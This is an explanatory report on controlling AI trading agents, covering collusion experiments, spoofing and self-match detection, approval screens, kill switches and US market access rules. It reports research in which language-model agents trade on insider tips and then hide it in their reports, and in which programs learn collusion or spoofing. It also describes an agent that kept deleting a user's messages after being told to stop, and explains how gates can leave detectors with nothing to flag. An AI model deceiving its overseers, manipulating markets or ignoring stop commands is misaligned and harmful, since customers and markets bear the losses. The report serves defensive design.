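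Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether trading agents punish a rival for deviating from cartel-like behavior. They copied a running market, forced one trader to deviate in the copy, and compared the rival's behavior in the two versions. In their main trading test, Q-learning programs traded almost as cautiously as a cartel, but the rival never reacted and deviating was profitable. Of nine language models prompted to set prices without further training, only one punished a price cut. This is fairly reassuring, because the agents that ordinary customers use are more like these prompted models than like Q-learning programs.

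Other learning programs do punish a rival for selling faster. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of neural-network agents, each of which had to sell 100 units over ten rounds. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly at first than competitive traders would, which got both agents better prices. When the researchers forced one agent to sell faster in the first round, the other sped up too, and the first agent lost more from this response than it had gained by selling early. But the market had only two traders and almost no random price movement, which makes it unusually easy to detect what a rival has done.

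Learning to collude also takes a lot of training. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods before their behavior stabilized. At one trade a minute during normal US trading hours, 20 million periods would take about 200 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that this much experimenting would be expensive for a real firm. Koulouris and Campajola's agents needed 400,000 rounds, or about four years at the same pace, and a firm could do most of that training in a simulator. Dou and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept.

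An order-size limit on each account would not help against collusion, because colluding traders send smaller orders. In Tran and Yu's market, cartel members trade about a quarter less than traders who compete.

### Who can detect common exposure, and what a halt does

A broker can add up the positions of all its agent accounts and see that, say, 15,000 accounts are buying shares in the same small company. It needs a comparison to interpret that number, because people also buy the same shares after good news. Fayaz and colleagues recommend comparing the overlap with that among agents that have no contact with each other. A broker could then cap the combined purchases of its agent accounts at a percentage of the share's daily volume. But this would mean rejecting one customer's reasonable order because of what other customers had bought, and the broker would still have no data on agents at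 other brokers.

An exchange can detect a sudden surge in selling across brokers, but it usually can't tell which customers placed the orders or whether they use AI agents. Many small orders also never reach its book. Regulators can combine more data. In the US, the Consolidated Audit Trail was built to link orders across brokers and exchanges, though brokers generally report to it the next day. It would help a regulator find 10,000 accounts that sold within the same ten minutes, but the regulator would need records from the brokers or the AI companies to learn which model each account used and what information that model had processed.

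If many traders sell at once and prices fall sharply, US exchanges can halt trading in all shares. They do so for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts do not apply late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges used 15-minute halts on four days in March 2020.

A market-wide halt gives people time to check the news, turn off faulty agents and place new buy orders. It can't help with a crash in one small company's shares, which would barely move the index, or with collusion, which causes no sudden fall. Crypto exchanges have no common halt, so agents can keep selling there.

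A halt also doesn't reduce anyone's position or correct a false belief. It works best if some traders use the time to reach a different conclusion and return as buyers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market design that copes with random traders may fail when traders make the same errors. During the experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, one agent mistook a report about an attack in March for news of a new attack and recorded the false claim in its shared notes. Two others adopted the claim within minutes. A fourth checked the story and published a correction seven and a half minutes after the original note, but the first agent was still describing a new attack when the experiment ended three days later.

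## Small orders that break market conduct rules

An order for 40 shares can satisfy every limit described so far and still break a market conduct rule. These rules concern how a trader's orders work together, what information the trader used, and sometimes why the trader sent the orders. A gate that checks each order's size and price has little data on any of these.

### Self-matches and spoofing

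Suppose the example account owns 40 shares of a company quoted at $49.90 to $50.10. The agent has an open order to sell them at $50.10, and nobody else is offering shares below $50.30. The agent then reads an encouraging report and sends an order to buy 40 shares at no more than $50.20. The gate allows the order because it is worth at most $2,008 and its limit price is 0.4% above the midpoint. The exchange then matches it with the agent's own sell order.

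This is a self-match, a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. The account still owns 40 shares, but the public record now includes 40 shares of trading in which nobody else took part. Doing this deliberately to create an impression of activity is wash trading, which is illegal. Under FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, unintentional trades between a firm's own orders generally count as genuine, but brokers must have procedures to prevent one algorithm or related algorithms from producing a pattern of them. FINRA was concerned that such trades may not reflect genuine interest in trading.

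A gate can prevent self-matches if it keeps a list of the account's open orders. For purchases, the rule is

reject if the buying price ≥ the account's lowest open selling price

This is slightly too strict, because cheaper shares from other sellers might have filled the buy order first. But the agent can cancel its old sell order and try again.

Spoofing is harder to detect. According to the CFTC, the US futures and swaps regulator, US law defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the order before it trades. A spoofer's buy orders can suggest demand that doesn't exist, and other traders may raise their prices in response. In one day of Nasdaq data from 2012, Nandi and colleagues found that when more buy orders than sell orders were waiting for Intel or Microsoft, the stock's price tended to rise within the next second.

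Traders often cancel orders for good reasons, so a cancellation alone is weak evidence of spoofing. The CFTC's 2013 guidance says that spoofing requires intent and that recklessness is not enough. Cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful. However, a single instance can break the law if the trader had the required intent, even if the order was partially filled. To infer intent, the CFTC considers market conditions, the person's pattern of trading and how their orders were filled.

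FINRA also prohibits "disruptive quoting", which it defines as a frequent pattern of events. A trader displays several orders on one side of the market, supply or demand changes, and the trader then completes a trade on the other side and cancels the displayed orders. The pattern can be spread over several exchanges.

An agent trading legitimately could produce the same events. Suppose it has three buy orders waiting when bad news arrives, so it sells the shares it owns and cancels the buy orders. If it had planned from the start to cancel them, the order records could be identical, because no field records intent. The gate also can't detect the pattern when the buy orders arrive, because the sale and cancellations come later. Blocking the cancellations would be a poor solution because a legitimate agent's outdated buy orders could still be filled.

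A program can also learn to spoof without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes an earlier simulation in which a program trained only to maximise profit discovered spoofing, as long as it could place and cancel limit orders. It learned by trial and error, like the colluding Q-learning programs.

### Two Claude models in a simulated market

Nandi and colleagues tested whether language models break conduct rules while doing legitimate work. The models traded a single instrument through an order book in the TradeGauntlet simulator. Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240, each lasting 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, then replied with new orders.

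In one task, the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other, it acted as a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to earn the difference between the two prices. Some prompts also included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

The researchers ran sessions with no gate, a per-order gate, or an aggregate gate. The per-order gate rejected an order if it was too large, would match the account's own order, or would leave orders waiting at a third price on the same side. The aggregate gate made the same checks and also capped the total waiting on each side at twice the number of lots that other traders usually displayed at the best price. They tested Haiku under all three conditions, but Sonnet only with no gate and with the aggregate gate.

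After each session, detection rules searched the record for self-matches and three patterns resembling spoofing. Every alert was for a self-match. The buying task produced none, which is unsurprising because an agent that only buys has no sell orders to match. The market-making results were more informative:

| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots both bought and sold |
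| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

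The last column gives the number of lots bought or sold, whichever is smaller, as a measure of how much two-sided trading the market maker completed. Averaged over the two prompts, the aggregate gate reduced this number for Sonnet by 3.2 lots (95% interval 1.9 to 4.3), or about 15%.

The limit on price levels accounted for 63 of the gate's 89 rejections of Sonnet's orders, the self-match check for 16 and the cap on the total for 9, so the cap was probably not the main cause. Sonnet often quoted at several prices, which is normal for a market maker. A gate with only the self-match check, which the study didn't test, would have prevented every alert and would probably have interfered less.

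The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder, which reduced its trading by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit. The reminder also seems to have made Haiku's replies less reliable. The simulator couldn't read at least one reply in 45 of Haiku's 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with 4 of 360 without it. The comparisons exclude these sessions, which could bias the results.

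Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to search for spoofing strategies that would avoid the detectors. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. They tried only one wording, so this doesn't show that Sonnet would always refuse. Other models might comply.

The study is a good test of how these gates interact with these agents, but it can't show how often real agents break conduct rules. The trading was simulated, both models came from one company, and the researchers wrote the market conditions, the gates and the detection rules.

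### When zero alerts are guaranteed

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. The gate rejects every order that would match another order from the same account, so the self-match detector has nothing to find. Sonnet's 16 rejected attempts show that it kept sending such orders with the gate in place. Alerts fell because of the gate, and someone who looked only at completed trades could mistake this for an improvement in the model.

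Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for limits on the total of waiting orders. For example, if other traders usually display 500 shares at the best price, the gate caps an account's waiting buy orders at 1,000 shares (twice that amount), and the detector raises an alert at 1,500 (three times that amount). The account's total is at most 1,000 when the gate accepts a new order, and it can only fall afterwards as orders trade or the agent cancels them. The total therefore can't reach 1,500, so the detector can't raise an alert.

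In general, if the gate's limit is *m* times the usual depth and the detector's threshold is *k* times, then

*m* < *k* means zero alerts of this kind

A broker that reported "no spoofing alerts since we introduced the gate" would be describing a consequence of its own settings. It would also have no alerts if the detector were broken or switched off, so it could not tell from their absence whether the detector could recognise a harmful pattern or whether the agents were trying to send one.

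A better test is to run the detector on every order the agent tried to send, including the rejected ones. The agent may change its behavior after a rejection, so these orders may still differ from the ones it would send without a gate. The broker can also test the detector on recorded order sequences already known to be harmful or harmless, without sending any of them to a market.

### False alerts

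Market makers are especially likely to set off false alerts because they cancel their old quotes and post new ones when the price moves. A market maker that replaces its buy orders just after selling shares has produced much of the sequence in FINRA's description of disruptive quoting.

Nandi and colleagues wrote a program for a legitimate market maker that replaced its quotes every three minutes. With no gate, their detection rules flagged this program in 34 of 40 sessions, but they raised no alerts in 500 sessions with five other legitimate programs. The false-alert rate therefore depends heavily on which legitimate programs a test includes. Almost any spoofing detector would look accurate in a test where the only legitimate programs were simple buyers.

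The fixed rules also missed some harmful patterns. A statistical detector trained on examples caught all of these, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions with a large, legitimate market maker. Its perfect detection rate is probably too optimistic, because the test patterns came from the same family as its training examples. Combining it with the fixed rules and a detector based on the ratio of orders to trades raised false alerts to 23 without catching anything more.

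A gate can make similar mistakes, with more immediate consequences, because a false rejection can stop a legitimate business from trading, whereas a false alert takes up an investigator's time. In one-hour sessions, the large market maker averaged 301 lots without a gate and 74 with the full aggregate gate, which repeatedly locked it out for cancelling too large a share of its orders.

Most customers' agents don't make markets, but those that move their limit orders every few minutes to follow the price also cancel many orders. A broker should include such agents in its tests.

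### Language models as traders and monitors

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in both roles. As traders, the models started each session with $100,000 and made 30 decisions over ten simulated days. The rules were simplified versions of those in the US, mainland China and Hong Kong, plus two invented sets. They included limits on daily price movements, short selling and selling shares on the day they were bought. A gate rejected orders that broke a rule or that the account couldn't carry out.

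On average, the gate rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. These rates don't reliably rank the models, because Astra sent no orders in about 42% of its sessions, which count as sessions with no rejections, and Kimi completed only 77% of its planned sessions. The prompt also left out some facts, such as how many shares the account had bought that day, so the models couldn't check every rule themselves.

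The prompt also seemed to affect how often the gate rejected orders. The gate rejected 14.6% of Astra's orders when the prompt described an aggressive trader and 3.2% when it described a conservative one. A prompt to make a profit while avoiding detection had no consistent effect compared with a neutral prompt. The price paths differed between these conditions, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the wording.

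In one record, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, stated a rule correctly and broke it in the same reply. The share price had risen 15.4%, and the model wrote that this was far beyond the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule, but the gate rejected the order.

As monitors, the models examined 900 trading records, half of which belonged to a manipulative pattern such as wash trading or spoofing. Luo and colleagues compared them with a statistical classifier:

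| Monitor | Share of alerts that were correct | Share of manipulative records found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Statistical classifier | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The classifier had trained on 900 labeled examples, while the language models had none, so the comparison favors the classifier. The comparison still suggests that a broker with labeled data should try a simple statistical method before paying for a language model to read every order. The language models did better when account names hinted at each trader's role, which real account numbers wouldn't do. The table shows their results without those hints.

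Far fewer than half of all records in a real market are manipulative, so a much larger share of the alerts would be false. Claude Fable's figures imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of the innocent records. If one record in 1,000 were manipulative and its error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 330 false alerts for every correct one.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead readers who use it to fill in missing information about intent. Luo and colleagues gave monitors 128 orders that the trading gate had rejected and asked whether each was acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 when it had the rules, the account's state and the order, and 19 when it also had the trader's explanation. An instruction to check the explanation against the facts reduced this to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect, so this may be a weakness of one model. Still, it takes little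 extra work to have a monitor judge the order before it reads the agent's explanation.

### Trading on inside information

Insider trading is buying or selling based on important information that isn't public, usually in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. An order for 40 shares looks the same whether the agent read a published report or a confidential email about a merger.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager at an invented firm, put it under pressure to perform and sent it an insider tip. GPT-4 could trade on the tip and then hide this from its manager, even though the prompt never told it to lie. The system instructions strongly affected how often it made the trade.

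In *When Agents Collude* (October 2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues repeated the scenario with seven models whose weights are public. They compared an agent working alone with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third decided. They ran each model 100 times under each combination of four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure.

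Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams in 68.2%. Under "existential pressure", the rate for teams was 95.6%. After a trade, both single agents and teams hid the tip's role in about 91% of their reports. Teamwork therefore mainly made the trade itself more likely. Agents that had filed a misleading report nearly always stood by it when the manager asked them directly.

Training helped considerably. After training on general examples of honest answers, with no trading scenarios, teams made the trade in 37% of runs. In a further stage, a small model trained for honesty guided the larger ones. With this guidance, teams kept up their deception under questioning in 15% of runs, down from 30%. That rate is still far too high for a broker to rely on training alone.

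These figures probably don't carry over to the agents that customers use today. The models tested, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, are much less capable than the current leading ones. Every run used the same scripted situation with an obvious temptation, and another language model judged the results.

Evidence on the effects of pressure also varies between settings. In a simulation of online commerce, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable increase in misleading messages when an agent's revenue was falling, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out even a doubling of the odds. Falling revenue is much weaker pressure than a threat to the agent's existence.

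Shkolnikov objects to treating such behavior as proof that a model has deceptive aims of its own, because the prompt supplies the role, the goal and the temptation. Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured each one's preference for denying that it had received the tip. This preference was 33 percentage points stronger for Gemma and 13 points stronger for Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip. The models were therefore responding to whether the answer could mislead someone, although the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question.

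This debate matters more for understanding language models than for designing a gate. Whether the aim came from the model or the prompt, the account has traded on inside information, and the agent's report is not a reliable way to detect that.

It is easier to control what the agent reads. If the example customer connected the agent to a work email account, the agent might read about an unannounced merger and buy shares in the target. Leaving the account disconnected removes that source. Financial firms keep restricted lists of companies they hold confidential information about, and a gate can check every order against such a list. The customer could do the same by taking their employer and its business partners off the approved list. A log of the documents the agent opened before each order would help an investigator, if the tool server keeps the log and the agent can't edit it.

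## Human approval, live monitoring and stopping an agent

When the example account's gate holds an order above $5,000, the customer has to decide whether to release it. The customer could instead approve every order, approve a strategy once and let the agent carry it out, or only get a notice after each trade. These arrangements take very different amounts of time, and some leave the customer no chance to stop a bad order.

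### Four ways to involve a person

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or refused an agent's requests in office tasks, such as sending a file to an auditor. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short prompt and 33.2 seconds with a screen that explained the combined effect of the agent's actions. The estimates below use the longer time for each approval and assume 5 seconds to read a notice and 10 minutes to read a strategy.

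| Arrangement | 10 orders a day | 500 orders a day | What the customer can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every order | 6 minutes | 4.6 hours | Any order |
| Approve orders above $5,000 | Under a minute | About 6 minutes | Large orders |
| Approve a strategy in advance | 10 minutes, once | 10 minutes, once | The whole plan, but no single order |
| Notice after the trade | 1 minute | 42 minutes | Only later orders |

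At 500 orders a day, the customer would receive an approval request every 47 seconds of the normal trading day and spend about 70% of the day answering them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or refused each of an agent's 18 everyday actions, taking about 8 seconds per action. At that faster pace, 500 approvals would take just over an hour. But the participants also approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

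The $5,000 threshold saves the most time. In the order history used earlier to choose a limit, 73 of 1,000 orders were worth between $5,000 and $10,000, so an agent sending 10 orders a day would trigger a request about every day and a half. At 500 orders a day, the number of requests can't rise much, because at most five purchases above $5,000 fit within the $30,000 daily limit. The estimate allows for an equal number of sales. Nobody would review the other 490 or so orders, most of which would have to be tiny.

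Approving a strategy in advance works well if the strategy is specific. "Buy $100 of each of these ten shares every Monday until March" gives the gate instruments, amounts and an end date to enforce. If the strategy is "Build a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers", the gate has almost nothing to enforce, so the customer would be approving orders that the agent hasn't chosen yet. A budget and a list of approved instruments would at least limit those orders.

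Notices suit small trades, where a mistake costs little to reverse. Few people will read 500 notices, so a daily summary of the largest orders, the total bought and the orders rejected is probably more useful. A reasonable combination for the example account would be an approved strategy with its own budget, the $5,000 threshold and a daily summary.

### What an approval screen should show

Suppose the account already owns 120 of the toolmaker's shares and the agent wants 80 more. The screen could look like this:

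| | |
| --- | --- |
| Order | Buy 80 shares of the toolmaker at no more than $100.20 |
| Cost | Up to $8,016 |
| Position afterwards | 200 shares, about $20,000, or 20% of the account |
| Maximum loss | $8,016 on this order, about $20,000 on the position |
| Rule triggered | Order above $5,000 |
| Your instruction | "Don't put too much into one company" |
| Request expires | In 15 minutes |

A customer who would readily approve buying 80 shares might object to having 20% of the account in one company. No rule in the account would catch this, because a rule can't check for "too much" without a specific number.

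Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval screen, each with 20 people. With a short prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. Adding the exact details, the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. Arranging the same facts around their combined effect reduced it to 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more). The facts therefore seem to matter more than their arrangement. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8% with the last screen.

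The most important line on an approval screen for an options order is the maximum loss. Only 3 of the 26 systems in Wang and Saxena's *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* require a person to approve every order in all configurations. Two of these are the broker products from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, and both still allow unlimited losses, because a customer with the right permissions can approve the sale of an uncovered call. If an agent drops the protective half of a spread, the customer sees what looks like a routine order that collects a premium. A line reading "Maximum loss: no limit" would make the risk much harder to miss. Blocking such orders outright would be safer still, because a tired customer couldn't approve one.

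The broker should calculate these figures and send the approval request through its own app, so that the agent can't write the request or answer it. If the request appeared in the agent's chat window, the agent could describe an order for 40 shares and submit one for 400, or misread "let me think" as a yes. Wang and Saxena also recommend tying the approval to a digest of the order, a short code calculated from its details, so that any later change to the order voids the approval.

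### Repeated requests and persuasive explanations

People get worse at reviewing as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At that rate, the example customer who approves 500 orders a day would catch few dangerous orders after the first 50.

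Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. But people in ordinary use also approved 97% of single requests. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. This is some support for having people approve strategies instead of orders, although people may reject a plan because they prefer another one.

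Asking to be consulted doesn't make people careful either. Yan had another 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the rules sent back to them. Overall, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to decide on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone.

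Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files and links 80 of them to users who had let the agent act without asking. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or deadlines more than growing trust.

These studies cover coding and everyday tasks. The clearest evidence from trading is a single, very expensive case in which a Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them.

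A good explanation from the agent can make human review worse. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased people's reliance on wrong advice unless the explanations also made the advice easier to check. In another study they cite, an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but raised their false confidence. An approval screen should therefore show the calculated facts first, and show the agent's case for the trade only if the customer asks.

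A broker could use Anthropic's method to measure how well its customers review approval requests. It would occasionally ask a customer to approve an obviously bad order, which the gate would block whatever the answer. A customer who approves the order needs fewer requests or a lower hard limit.

### Releasing a held order

At a brokerage, the person who releases an order from a soft block is usually an employee. FINRA lists several effective practices for these releases. The firm writes down the steps for handling a held order, and staff record what they found and why they released it. A separate supervisory review checks whether those reasons were appropriate, and the firm uses the results when it assesses its controls. FINRA also recommends training traders on when to release an order.

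For the 80 toolmaker shares, the written steps might be to confirm the share and the direction, compare the quantity with the agent's recent orders, check the resulting position and look for news that explains the trade. A recorded reason such as "Matches the rebalancing plan approved on 2 November, position stays below 25%" gives the second reviewer two claims to check, while "Looks fine" gives none. The employee should give their own reason, because copying the agent's doesn't show that they checked the trade.

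The separate review doesn't have to cover every release. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten trading firms and found that some rechecked a random sample of the market-abuse alerts that staff had closed. At others, a few people handled a large volume of alerts. A second look is most useful in that situation, but also hardest to find time for.

A private customer has no supervisor but can review a month's approved orders in one sitting. This makes it easier to notice that they have approved ten orders for the same company's shares than when they approve each order separately.

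### Live monitoring

Unlike approval of a single order, monitoring is meant to detect problems across many orders. EU rules require firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time, and ESMA notes that a firm's trading can still count as algorithmic when a trader must authorise the orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must either the risk management function or another independent control function.

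The trader knows what the strategy is supposed to do but may want to give a losing strategy more time, so the second line must be able to overrule the trader. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent. It also does not accept an IT department as the second line, because IT staff lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

Most customers with an agent have only the first line. A separate program that can pause the agent is a partial substitute for the second, because it applies thresholds that the customer chose before any money was at stake. For the example account, these might be:

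| Alert | Threshold | Automatic response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated rejections | 3 in a row, or 20 in a day | Hold every order for approval |
| Unusual activity | Three times the usual number of orders in an hour | Hold every order for approval |
| Loss | 3% of the account in a day | Block purchases and phone the customer |
| Missing records | No update from the broker for one minute | Block purchases |

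Repeated rejections should trigger an alert even though the gate stopped every order. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. A trading agent might similarly switch to a related share after a rejection. ESMA wants repeated soft blocks to alert monitoring staff. The thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's coding agent, which returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

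The loss threshold depends on how much the account normally moves. If its daily standard deviation is 1% and returns follow a normal distribution, an alert at a 1% loss would go off on about 40 trading days a year, and the customer would soon ignore it. An alert at 3% would go off about once in three years. Real markets have more large moves than a normal distribution predicts, so both alerts would probably go off more often in a turbulent year.

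### The order log and the agent's reasons

After an alert, someone has to work out what happened. An agent can explain its decisions fluently, but the explanation is also model-generated text and may not show why the agent acted as it did.

Suppose the agent's note reads "bought 40 shares after strong results". The order log shows that the gate passed an order for 40 shares at 10:02:10 and that the order filled a second later. The reply never reached the agent, so it sent the order again at 10:02:40, and the account now holds 80 shares. The note accurately records the agent's one decision but omits the second purchase.

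To reconstruct events, an investigator needs the full order as the gate received it, the quote and running totals at that moment, the result of each rule, any approval and the screen the person saw, and the broker's reports of fills and cancellations. The log should also include rejected orders and the version of the model. The gate or broker has to write it, in a place where the agent can't edit it. The agent's reasons are worth keeping next to the log, since they may reveal that it misread an article, but the log has to settle what was bought and when. (Firms also have legal duties to keep records.)

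### Stopping an agent

Telling an agent to stop doesn't reliably stop it. Yan describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and didn't stop when she told it to. A kill switch works outside the model. According to FIA, it typically blocks new orders and cancels all working ones, but may still allow orders that reduce risk. Only 5 of the 22 order-placing systems that Wang and Saxena scored have monitoring with a kill switch enforced outside the model.

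For the example account, the steps would be:

1. **Stop new orders.** The customer sets the gate to reject everything from the agent. This has to come first, because otherwise the agent could replace each order as the customer cancels it.
2. **Cancel open orders.** The customer cancels the waiting purchases and checks the broker's confirmations, since some shares may trade before the cancellation arrives. Stop orders that protect existing holdings should usually stay.
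3. **Revoke credentials.** The customer disables the agent's keys and any scheduled tasks, then checks that an old key no longer works. The customer's own login must keep working, because the last step may require trades.
4. **Decide about positions.** A person reviews what the account now holds and chooses what to keep, sell or hedge.

A product's "off" button may not stop all of an agent's trading. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested its in-app agent before release, disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. A customer who disables such an agent could still find new purchases in the account later.

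The switch also has to work when the agent's computer fails. FIA recommends that exchanges offer firms an independent way to view and cancel their orders. Many exchanges can also cancel a firm's orders automatically if its connection drops. FIA wants this to be optional because it can also add risk, for example by cancelling an order that was protecting a position.

Selling everything automatically can go badly. According to NexusFi, a website for traders, one user's program reached its daily loss limit in December 2022 while holding 14 S&P 500 futures contracts. The kill switch sent a market order to sell them, but the exchange was rejecting market orders during a Federal Reserve announcement. The program waited for a confirmation that never came and then shut down, leaving the contracts with no protective orders. At $50 a point per contract, every 10-point fall in the index would have cost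 $7,000. This is only one trader's story, but the same fault could easily occur in any program that can shut down without confirming that its exit order was filled.

### Half-finished hedges

Stopping an agent between two related trades can leave the account with more risk than completing both or making neither. If the agent sends the two halves of the put spread described earlier as separate orders and the sale fills first, a kill switch that cancels all open orders will cancel the protective purchase. The account then holds only the sold put, which has a much larger maximum loss than the spread.

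After a stop, the gate can reduce this problem by still allowing orders that lower the account's maximum loss. A person could then buy the missing put or buy back the one the agent sold. To close a complete spread, the person should buy back the sold put first. Sending both halves as a single order avoids the problem, but not every hedge allows this. A fund that buys shares on one exchange and sells index futures on another will always briefly have only one side in place.

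The person who presses the kill switch needs a list of linked positions, prepared in advance. FIA recommends that an exchange's kill switch warn users about its consequences. A warning such as "this will cancel the protective half of 3 spreads" would be more useful than "are you sure?"

### Authorising a restart

Anyone who monitors the agent should be able to order a stop, because a mistaken one usually leads only to some missed trades. Restarting the agent should be harder. FIA advises that a trader should not be able to override a kill switch that the broker has activated. At a trading firm, it makes sense for the independent risk function to authorise the restart, because a trader who is losing money while the system is off has a reason to hurry. The agent should not be able to restart itself.

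Whoever authorises a restart should first know what caused the problem. Knight Capital's staff removed code from seven working servers before they understood the fault, and the losses grew. The gate's running totals, open orders and positions also have to match the broker's records before the agent restarts.

The agent's own information needs the same check. Lobstar Wilde gave away its coins after its creator restarted it in a new conversation that lacked the record of where most of them had come from. A restarted trading agent should get its holdings and their history from the broker, not from its old messages.

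The customer can then issue a new key and start with tighter limits, for instance by approving every order for the first day. Approving 10 orders a day takes about six minutes. If there are no faults that day, the customer can return the threshold to $5,000.

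## What regulators require, and who answers for a customer's agent

American and European rules require many firms to check orders before they reach a market, but the firms choose the limits. No regulator sets the example account's $10,000 ceiling. Nearly all of the duties fall on the firm that runs the trading software or handles its orders, which works reasonably well when one firm does both. When a customer connects an AI company's agent to a brokerage account, the broker handles orders from software it doesn't run, and it is less clear who answers for a bad trade.

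### The US market access rule

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule behind the Knight Capital case, covers brokers and dealers that can trade on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private marketplace that matches orders), or that give customers this access. Neither the customer nor the company that makes the customer's agent has duties under the rule.

The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these controls:

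| Control | What the broker must do |
| --- | --- |
| Credit and capital | Reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a total set in advance, with finer limits by sector or security where appropriate |
| Erroneous orders | Reject orders outside appropriate price or size limits, and orders that look like duplicates |
| Legal conditions | Reject orders that don't meet legal requirements, or that are for securities the customer may not trade |
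| Access | Let only approved people and accounts use the trading systems |
| Surveillance | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades |

The rule requires limits to be "appropriate" and the whole system to be "reasonably designed", but it gives no figures. An examiner therefore has to judge whether, for example, a $5 million order limit makes sense for a broker whose agent accounts hold $1,700 each.

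The credit and erroneous-order controls exist to limit the broker's own financial exposure. An agent might spend the example account's $100,000 over several days on 25 purchases of about $4,000 each, all in badly chosen companies. Because the customer has paid in full, the broker has almost nothing at risk and no reason under these controls to reject the orders. The broker risks much more if the agent sells options or trades with borrowed money, because the customer might then owe more than they can pay.

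Some retail orders may also fall outside the rule, which defines market access as access to an exchange or alternative trading system. If a wholesale firm fills a small order itself, the order reaches neither. The retail broker still has a general duty to supervise its business, but that duty doesn't specify checks for each order.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with one exception. By written contract, it can give specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer and has better information about the person behind the orders. Even then, the first broker remains responsible, and it can't hand over the credit and erroneous-order controls at all. It therefore can't rely on the AI company's software, or on limits the customer chose, to meet its own duty. FINRA has found brokers that used vendors' tools without understanding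 how they worked, and others that took no part in setting the financial thresholds for their orders, leaving that to an exchange or alternative trading system.

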